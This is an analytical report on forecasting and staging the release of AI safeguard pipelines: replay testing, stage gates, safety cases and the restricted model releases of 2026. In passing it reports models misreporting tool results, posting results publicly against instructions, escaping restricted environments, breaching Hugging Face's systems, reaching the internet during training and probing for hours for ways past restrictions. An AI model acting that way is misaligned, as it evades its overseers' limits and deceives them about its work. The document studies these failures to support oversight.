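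Extremist content accounts for part of that gap. The difficult prompts never drew it from any of the models, so they predicted no change three times and were wrong each time. Without those three cases, the replays were right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 out of 10. Over all 27 changes, including the small ones, the replays were right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Replays still seem to predict changes better, but by a smaller margin than 92% to 54%.

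A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that misbehaviour rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the replays' estimates were closer to the actual rates than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were not more accurate overall. They beat the baseline for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't know beforehand which group a kind of misbehaviour will fall into.

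Four of the forecasts show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning rejects | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

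The replays predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would misreport the results of its tools. A developer who had seen that forecast before release could have delayed the model or warned users. But the replays also predicted a fall in calculator hacking, in which the model does sums in its web browser while acting as if it had searched for something. The rate instead about tripled, which made the forecast about 21 times too low.

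To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The replies contained misbehaviour at different rates from those in real use, although a perfect copy of the live product should have matched them. This mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the test software and the live system, which they have since fixed. The Ariane engineers had a similar problem when they replaced the navigation units with software stand-ins.

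OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and revised it afterwards, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the replays look worse by comparison. The replays still beat the difficult prompts on frequency (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result no longer counts as confirmation because they made a correction after seeing the data.

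Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method with public data. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. That is too unreliable for a release decision, but it allows a rough check on a company's claims.

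### When the model acts as well as talks

Replays are hardest for agents that edit files, run programs or send messages. The new model may take an action that the old one never tried, so there is no record of what would happen next. Connecting an untested model to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

To replay sessions that use tools, OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, showing a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. When the simulator had little information, the judge mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected by chance, when the simulator also had the original session, the matching version of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to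 network services. The judge may miss differences that would affect an agent's behaviour, but the result suggests that replays need not be limited to chat.

### What replays and attack trials leave out

Replays can easily miss rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has roughly a 10% chance of containing even one example. Sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for this when estimating how often failures occur, could help with dangers that already appear in the records, but not with those that arise only because the new model can do something new.

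Users also adapt to a model's responses. Suppose someone asks the old model a question, gets a refusal and tries two other wordings. The record contains both refusals, and the new model has to answer the third wording. If it would have answered the first, the rest of that conversation would not have happened. Williams and colleagues found no real benefit from simulating several turns in early experiments, so this may not matter much when comparing average rates between similar models. It matters more for attackers, who choose each message based on how the last one failed.

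OpenAI's replays grade only what the model writes, so they don't show whether an output filter would have blocked a bad reply. They also could not have revealed the bug in Anthropic's prototype that sent users 128 tokens too many. The recorded conversations come only from people who got past the account checks in force at the time.

The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would help with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, and the rate in real use was the same to one decimal place. But that rate doesn't measure how long a determined person would need to get such help. Attack trials have the opposite weakness. Anthropic's trial of the production-grade filters found one high-risk breach in 198,000 hostile queries, but it didn't measure how many hostile users Claude has. The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to fill this gap by asking experts how many attackers there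 might be, what resources they have and how long they would persist. Multiplying these guesses by a breach rate gives an estimate of the remaining risk, but the guesses are likely to be its weakest part.

A developer could also replay conversations through the complete pipeline and count the harmless ones that get no answer. Anthropic did something close to this with live traffic when it ran its filters in shadow mode for a month. But the filters didn't block anything, so users whose requests were flagged didn't have to rephrase them, complain or give up.

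## Designing a staged rollout

A developer has to let users try the complete pipeline to see how they react when a safeguard blocks them. A staged rollout limits how many people face the pipeline's faults at once. One sensible order is staff use, shadow mode, a small vetted group, a small random share of users, and then wider release.

### From staff to the public

When staff use the pipeline, the company can see how it handles long, messy work that testers didn't think to include, and employees can explain in detail what went wrong. Failures mostly put employees at risk, along with anyone the model can reach over the internet. The company can cut off access within minutes and restore its own files from backups.

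OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal rollout of a model that works by itself for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

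This is good evidence that staff use can find problems that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repair will hold, because the replays covered only situations OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate how rare the remaining failures are.

A rollback can't undo what a model has already made public, as one incident during internal testing shows. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on the company's Slack, but the model also posted them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several people in a public programming competition had already seen the method and used it. The method was harmless, but if the post had contained working attack code, people could have copied that too before OpenAI closed it.

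In shadow mode, as in Anthropic's month-long run, the safeguard processes users' private conversations but doesn't change the responses they get. The developer can undo the rollout by just switching the safeguard off. If a filter flags 5,000 of a million requests and reviewers find that 360 of 400 randomly chosen flagged requests are harmless, the filter would wrongly block about 0.45% of traffic. Shadow mode reveals much less about missed attacks, which are scattered among the other 995,000 requests. It is also harder to use with a safeguard that changes the request, because the developer has to generate a second answer and hide it from the user.

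A small vetted group, such as security teams at 50 companies, uses the new model for real work. Its members find out whether the safeguards hinder legitimate specialists and whether the model makes mistakes on systems its developer has never seen. The members and their customers bear the risk. Because the developer knows who the members are, it can revoke access, warn all of them and ask them to delete files, but it can't undo what they have already learned from the model's answers.

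A developer can release the new pipeline to a small random share of accounts, perhaps 1%, to reach people who would never volunteer for a trial. They may not know they are in one, which raises questions of consent. The developer can compare these accounts fairly with the other 99% and return them to the old version, but can't undo what the model did in the meantime. Random selection also doesn't keep attackers out, since someone with 200 accounts has an 87% chance of getting at least one into a 1% sample.

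Wider release exposes everyone to the risks, and it reveals rare failures and attacks that spread from person to person. It also gives human reviewers more work. If one use in 1,000 needs a five-minute review, 300,000 uses a week take 25 hours to review, while 30 million take 2,500 hours, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. Safeguards can therefore weaken as use grows, even if the software stays the same. The developer of a hosted model can restore the previous version, although customers may have built products on the new one. If people can download the weights, the developer can't recall the copies they have made.

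### How many clean uses are enough

If n uses produce no severe failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per use is about 3/n, the same rule given earlier for hours of attack. This assumes that uses are independent and that each has the same small chance p of a severe failure. The chance of seeing no severe failure in n uses is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p reaches about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300,000 uses without a severe failure.

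| Number of uses | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fails | Chance of at least one failure if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |

These figures assume that the developer notices every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, 100,000 uses have a 39% chance of revealing a one-in-100,000 failure, and ruling out that rate takes 600,000 uses with no detected failure. To estimate how much monitoring catches, the developer can plant known failures in the records and count how many the monitors find. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the estimate could be too high.

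A single failure raises the requirement from 300,000 uses to about 474,000, and two failures raise it to about 630,000. The developer should fix the number in advance, because a team that keeps extending a stage until the result looks good will pass too many unsafe systems. If engineers repair the fault instead of extending the stage, the count should start again, since the earlier uses tested a different pipeline.

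Uses by the same person are not independent, so the number of users can matter more than the total number of uses. A failure that affects one user in 1,000, in 1% of that person's uses, occurs in one use in 100,000 overall. If 300 employees use the model 1,000 times each, the company gets its 300,000 uses, but there is a 74% chance that none of the employees is an affected user. If 300,000 people used it once each, the chance of missing the failure would be 5%. A stage therefore needs a minimum number of users as well as uses.

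The size of the next stage also affects how many severe failures could occur. After n uses without a severe failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. At that rate, a next stage of 10n uses would produce about 30 severe failures, however large n is, while a stage of 2n uses would produce about six. A developer that wants to expand faster than this has to rely on stopping the rollout soon after the first failure.

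### Who is missing from the early stages

Vetting is supposed to keep attackers out, so a vetted group provides little evidence about attacks. If one request in 10,000 from the public is harmful and vetting excludes 95% of attackers, only about one request in 200,000 from the vetted group is harmful. A stage of 100,000 requests would contain 0.5 harmful requests on average. Even if the pipeline answered every harmful request, the stage would have a 61% chance of ending with no successful attacks.

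The same stage measures common errors well. A false refusal rate of 2.5% would produce about 2,500 false refusals, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.1 percentage points if the uses were independent. Early stages therefore measure false refusals and accidents much better than resistance to misuse. But the false refusal rate among early users may not match the public's. Network administrators ask about attacks more often than most people do, so a cyber filter will probably refuse them more often. If the developer gives vetted users looser filters, it is also testing a different pipeline from the one the public will get.

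Releasing the system to a random share of users avoids the bias that comes from vetting them, but few of them will be attackers. In 300,000 uses, only about 30 requests would be harmful, and an attacker with a working method might save it until the wider release. To get evidence about misuse, the developer needs to hire people at each stage to attack the same version that users have.

### Comparing the new pipeline with the old

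A change in results after a launch may have nothing to do with the launch. If someone discloses a serious software flaw that week, many more people will ask about attacks, and false refusals will rise under any pipeline. To separate the launch's effect from that of outside events, the developer needs to keep some users on the old version.

To make this comparison, the developer should randomly assign whole accounts rather than individual requests, because otherwise a user who got a refusal could resend the question and might reach the other version. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false refusals from 2.5% to 2%, each group needs about 14,000 independent harmless requests. Distinguishing a severe failure rate of two in 100,000 from one in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million uses in each group. Small randomised stages can therefore compare rates of common problems such as false refusals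 well, but not rates of rare, severe failures.

A developer can continue the experiment after launch by keeping a comparison group on the old pipeline. For example, it might move 95% of accounts to the new pipeline and leave a random 5% on the old one for three months. This can reveal slow effects, such as users learning to phrase questions so that the filter accepts them. But the developer has to maintain two pipelines, and attackers can look for accounts on the weaker one. If the old pipeline has a known dangerous flaw, the developer shouldn't leave anyone on it for comparison.

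Some safeguards, such as identity checks or a monitor that watches all of a customer's agents, apply to a whole organisation. A stepped-wedge release suits these better. Every organisation gets the new pipeline, at a randomly assigned time.

| Group of organisations | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Old | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New |

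In week 2, false refusals might rise from 2% to 3% in group A and from 2% to 2.6% in the other two groups. The pipeline would then account for about 0.4 percentage points of group A's increase, and other events that week would account for the remaining 0.6. By week 4 no group is left on the old version, so analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the change. They also need many organisations, because one unusual customer can distort the results of a small group. An ordinary rollout that starts with volunteers may follow the same schedule, but its early and late groups differ in more than their start dates.

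### Changing several safeguards at once

If engineers tighten the input filter, retrain the model's refusals and add a monitor between two stages, any of these changes could be responsible for a fall in failures. OpenAI changed its long-running model and several of its safeguards before restoring staff access. That made sense for a company trying to fix a problem quickly, but makes it hard to tell which changes helped. A developer can avoid this problem by making one change per stage, or by assigning different changes to random sets of accounts, as in factorial designs in medicine.

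The clearest way to measure a safeguard's contribution is to switch it off for some users, but this may be unacceptable on a live service. Without the safeguard, the AI system could give someone working attack code, and the victims would be outsiders who gained nothing from the experiment. Comparing two versions of a filter is easier to justify when both have already passed a combined trial.

The developer can also test how much the later safeguards would catch without switching any safeguard off. For example, it could let the model answer 100 requests that the input filter blocked, run the output filter in the background, and show users only the original refusal. If the later safeguards stop 95 of the 100, the input filter was the only protection against at most five. The developer would need to store the answers securely and give any agent simulated tools so that it couldn't act on a blocked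 request. Attack trials would still be needed, because this method can't show what an attacker would have tried after seeing an answer.

### A sample stage gate

Developers should write a stage gate before anyone has seen the results, when there is less pressure to excuse bad results. The following hypothetical gate covers a move from a vetted group to a random 1% of accounts.

| Item | Condition |
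| --- | --- |
| Configuration | The model, filters, cutoffs and interface stay fixed throughout the stage |
| Minimum exposure | 375,000 uses by at least 3,000 people, over at least 28 days |
| Severe accidents | None confirmed, and monitoring finds at least 80% of planted failures |
| False refusals | The upper end of the 95% interval is below 3% |
| Resistance to misuse | Hired attackers spend 2,000 hours on the same configuration without finding a universal jailbreak |
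| Decision-maker | The head of safety, by name, decides in writing; the heads of security and research can each veto expansion |
| Stopping conditions | One confirmed severe failure, a serious alert that nobody has cleared within 30 minutes, or a monitoring outage of 15 minutes |
| Rollback | Staff can return every account to the previous version within 10 minutes and have rehearsed this in the past month |
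| Expiry | Approval lapses after 90 days, or earlier if a component on the retest list changes |

The exposure figures follow from the earlier arithmetic. With 80% detection, ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes 375,000 clean uses. If a kind of user makes up one in 1,000 of the vetted population, a group of 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one. The 2,000 hours would limit the plausible rate of universal jailbreaks to about one per 670 hours, which may be far too high for a very dangerous capability.

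Several of these conditions have precedents in company policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI proposed training guidelines in September 2026, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Under these guidelines, any one of several senior managers could veto a training run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

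The 30-minute limit resembles a rule described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is useful because uncertainty leads to a pause. Under the opposite rule, the system could keep running after a confusing alert late at night until someone proved that it was dangerous.

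METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include conditions for halting development, schedules for evaluations and some form of oversight. There is less agreement about the numbers a gate should use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change. Statistics can show that a failure rate is probably below one in 100,000, but not whether that rate is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that, under the EU's AI Act, neither a company's safety team nor its managers should make that moral judgement alone, and that it should draw on what society as a whole finds acceptable.

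### Changes that call for a new combined trial

Retesting everything after every edit would make developers reluctant to fix small faults. A retest list identifies the changes that could alter how the safeguards work together:

- **A new or retrained model.** Filters and probes may fit it badly, and it may be able to do more harm when they fail. Under the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that crosses a capability threshold also needs a fresh assessment of its safeguards.
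- **A replaced filter or a looser cutoff.** Either could let through requests that the later safeguards have never met. For a tighter cutoff, a period in shadow mode may be enough, since the main risk is more false refusals.
- **A different order or timing.** This includes a chat window that starts showing answers sooner.
- **New tools, memory or running time.** With OpenAI's long-running model, each action could look acceptable by itself while the whole sequence led to something that nobody would have approved.
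- **A new group of users.** New languages or looser account checks can change both the requests and who sends them.
- **A severe failure.** The repaired pipeline needs its own trial, including attacks that differ from the one that succeeded.

For smaller changes, such as a reworded refusal message, the developer can rerun stored attacks and harmless requests. Small changes can add up, so a full trial every few months also makes sense, whether or not anything on the list has happened.

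### Joining the evidence in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context. Each expansion of a staged rollout changes that context, so an argument that 3,000 vetted specialists can use a pipeline safely doesn't cover a random 1% of the public, even if the software is identical.

For the sample gate, the main claim might be that a random 1% of accounts can use this configuration for 90 days with acceptable risk. The developer could support it with narrower claims, each with its own evidence (these examples are also invented).

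| Claim | Evidence | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output filter recognises working attack code | It caught 99% of stored examples when it received the whole answer | Component trial |
| The interface waits for the filter's verdict | Engineers checked the design, and attackers never saw a blocked answer | Design review and combined trial |
| A universal jailbreak takes long, skilled work to find | Attackers found none in 2,000 hours | Combined trial |
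| Severe accidents are rare | Monitoring found none in 375,000 uses | Live use by the vetted group |
| Staff can withdraw the release quickly | The last rehearsal took eight minutes | Rollback exercise |

The claims depend on each other. The filter's 99% applies only if it receives whole answers, which is why the claim about the interface is needed. The 375,000 uses support the claim about accidents but add almost nothing to the claim about jailbreaks. Because those uses came from specialists, the developer must also explain why ordinary users wouldn't have many more accidents. If it can't, it could start with 0.1% of accounts.

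thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, is examining at OpenAI: training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim relies heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts means little if the monitor would have missed them. Similarly, 375,000 uses with no detected failure mean little if monitoring finds few of the failures.

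A safety case should also state what would invalidate it. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable and includes foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. In a staged rollout, the retest list can supply many of these conditions.

### Stated policy and demonstrated practice

The European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, lists staged access as one example of a safety measure. A developer can limit access to vetted users, expand it gradually based on monitoring after release, or initially withhold the model's weights from public download. Because these are examples, a company can follow the Code without using the five stages described here, and two companies that both claim to stage access may do very different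 things. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of its safety framework under the Code.

OpenAI made two more specific statements after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They are a useful model for a stage gate, but they don't commit OpenAI to using one when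 it releases a model to users.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. At every stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. During training, the company relies more on isolation and monitoring. After release, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on system-level controls. Assessing the protections together is the right approach for a safeguard pipeline, because a strong score for one part doesn't show that the whole is sufficient. OpenAI adds that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee may review and oversee these decisions, but it doesn't promise that they always will.

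There is some evidence of the policy in use. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on internal tests of honesty and of staying within its permissions, so a bad result can stop a launch. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the live internet in September, that OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

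OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September incident because OpenAI built the expanded system after the attack and knew what it had to catch. Both results come from OpenAI's own accounts and concern models in training or evaluation, so neither shows how well the company would detect misuse by outside customers.

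IT之家 also reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the order may take much longer to arrive. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide whether the concern is real. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour even if OpenAI met every target. For a rollout, the developer should measure the whole interval from the failure until the last affected account is back on the old version.

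Outside checks may eventually provide better evidence. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations will get access to internal models, data and monitoring systems, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The first assessments focus on training and internal use, so the safeguards in customer products will need a separate examination.

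## What staged AI releases have shown

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the other three over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI studied during that time.

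### Four sizes of GPT-2

OpenAI gave four research partners early access to the larger GPT-2 models. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, and two other universities worked on bias and on detecting GPT-2's text. OpenAI also built its own detectors and monitored public forums for signs of misuse.

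The detectors had to tell GPT-2's text from human writing in samples with equal amounts of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The table compares a detector trained on the smallest model's text with one trained on the largest model's.

| Released in 2019 | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy of detector trained on smallest model | Accuracy of detector trained on largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
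| February | 124 million | 99% | 97% |
| May | 355 million | 97% | 97% |
| August | 774 million | 91% | 97% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 79% | 96% |

With only the smallest model available, researchers could have built a detector that was 99% accurate without knowing that it would misclassify a fifth of the samples in a test on the largest. OpenAI reduced this problem in May by publishing sample text from all four models, so that outsiders could train detectors for models they didn't have.

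Smaller models were a better guide to how human readers would react. In the first Cornell study, readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two larger models, which was similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up study without hand-picking also found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. However, OpenAI said in an early version of its report that the 774-million model sometimes wrote better text than the largest one, while later work found that the largest was generally better. The two largest models also showed no statistically significant difference in gender, race or religious bias, but they differed in how they handled a language written in a non-Latin script.

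OpenAI could have done most of this research without releasing anything, because it already had all four models. The early releases added evidence about how the public used the models. Developers built tools for writing and programming, which OpenAI took as a sign that larger models would be useful too. On the forums, OpenAI found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and no sign that anyone was writing code to misuse the models. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals, the groups most able to misuse the model.

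But the partners also found that further training on extremist writing led GPT-2 to produce text consistent with the ideology, and that this text was much harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI released the largest model anyway, partly because it had seen little planned misuse. That was a reasonable judgement, but OpenAI had no agreed rule for weighing what the model could do against what people seemed to be doing with it. Solaiman and colleagues call the need for such a framework urgent.

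OpenAI also lost some control over the release schedule when a group at Brown University built and published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it was possible. By then, withholding the largest version could delay a capable attacker but probably not stop one.

### The Stable Diffusion leak

Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages in 2022. According to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the company first gave people access to a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says that researchers who received access in the first stage could get the weights.

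Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, reportedly appeared on the message board 4chan before its release date, and users there generated pornographic images of celebrities with it. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to August 17, 2022. Once the model was out, Stability AI could no longer control who got it, monitor how they used it or take it back.

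The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 0.2% chance of passing on the weights, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did. OpenAI had only four formal partners for GPT-2, all under legal agreements, and some partners could get text samples from the larger models without receiving the weights. That made leaks less likely, but negotiating each agreement took a lot of work.

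A developer that releases downloadable weights in stages therefore controls only the first copy. The restricted releases of 2026 used hosted models, which their developers could switch off.

### Four restricted releases in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted access to a powerful new model. Their reasons differed, so the first users could provide different kinds of evidence.

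| Model | First users | Main reason for the limit | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations | Let defenders find and fix software flaws first | Verified US public-sector security teams can use a successor, Mythos 5.2 (November 30) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | About 20 customers approved by the US government | Government review and testing with partners | OpenAI released its successor, Astra (September) |
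| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Selected organisations | Control access to "Critical" cyber capabilities | OpenAI cancelled the release of a follow-up, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | A limited group | Safety concerns | Google withheld it from the public (September 30) |

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to companies and institutions that maintain important code, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2. Anthropic then announced about 150 more participants, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each new participant had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

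OpenAI restricted access to Sol at the request of the Trump administration, as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold but might create unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. Customers could help find such risks by connecting the model to their own software, but 20 customers is a small sample. If a fault affected one customer in 20, a random group of 20 would have only a 64% chance of including anyone who could discover it.

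OpenAI expected to make Sol more widely available "in the coming weeks". An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release. A time limit can keep a review from going on too long, but it doesn't ensure reviewers learn enough before it expires. A stage gate would also need to specify which results justify wider release.

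OpenAI already had a threshold to apply to Astra, the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in its Preparedness Framework. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might reach that level. The company said it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards. When it released Astra in September, it said it would keep the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Other users faced the safeguards described earlier. The threshold helped determine when Astra needed stronger protection, but deciding when to give more people the full cyber capabilities requires a separate test of whether that protection works.

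At the end of September, Google decided to withhold Argon, its most powerful model, from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Safety concerns are a reason to begin with a small group, but a useful stage also needs a condition for ending the restriction.

### A head start for defenders

Giving defenders a head start and testing safeguards can require opposite choices about which requests to block. Defenders need to ask how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but a public filter should often block such requests. According to *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, probes monitored the vetted users for misuse but did not block their requests.

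This suited the programme's purpose, but it also meant that months of use by partners would reveal little about how often blocking filters would frustrate legitimate users, and nothing about how well they would resist attack. The first stage differed from a public release both because it lacked these filters and because its users were vetted.

Anthropic said in April that it would test new safeguards by introducing them with an upcoming Claude Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). This is a sensible way to find ordinary faults, such as a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. But results from a weaker model may not transfer to a stronger one, for the same reason that the navigation unit's record on Ariane 4 was a poor guide to Ariane 5. Anthropic would still need to test the new safeguards with the more capable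 model.

The two purposes also have different timelines. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and might release them without adequate safeguards. Defenders would then lose their head start even if Anthropic never widened access to its own model. Even after 10,000 flaws are found, each one remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic identified checking, disclosing and patching the flaws as the bottleneck.

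In the same announcement, Anthropic said that general access to Mythos-level cyber capabilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Within 10 days it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a Mythos-class model. The release was consistent with that statement because Fable 5 did not offer the public those cyber capabilities. Filters redirected many requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. A less restricted version of the same model, Mythos 5, was for vetted organisations.

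Anthropic has since widened access to both versions in several steps:

- On August 21, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.
- On September 1, Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
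- In November, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Organisations could apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.
- On November 30, it offered Mythos 5.2 to verified government security teams, as announced in Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

Fable's filters also became less restrictive in practice. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks doesn't show this, because a filter that misses more attacks also blocks fewer requests. Only an attack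 trial could show whether the filters became more accurate or weaker.

Blocked users now get an answer from another model, which makes false refusals harder to count. If a network administrator's harmless question goes to Opus 4.8, she gets an answer, so the case may not count as a false refusal, but she loses whatever the more capable model would have added. A developer that uses such a fallback should therefore measure how much worse the replacement answers are, as well as how many requests get no answer.

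Some of the pre-release results for Mythos 5.2 could have served as a stage gate, where a company widens access only if a measured rate falls below a fixed number. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened restricted environment, and it could solve most of them only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, the new models were more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect they were being tested. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic warned that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

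### What OpenAI learned from its own staff

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the internal rollout described earlier, in which it paused staff access to a long-running model and later restored access with more monitoring. The incidents show fairly clearly why the company's existing tests missed the misbehaviour.

One reason was that the new model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In the incident that ended with the public post on GitHub, it spent an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on its internet access, so a 20-minute test would have recorded it as obeying them.

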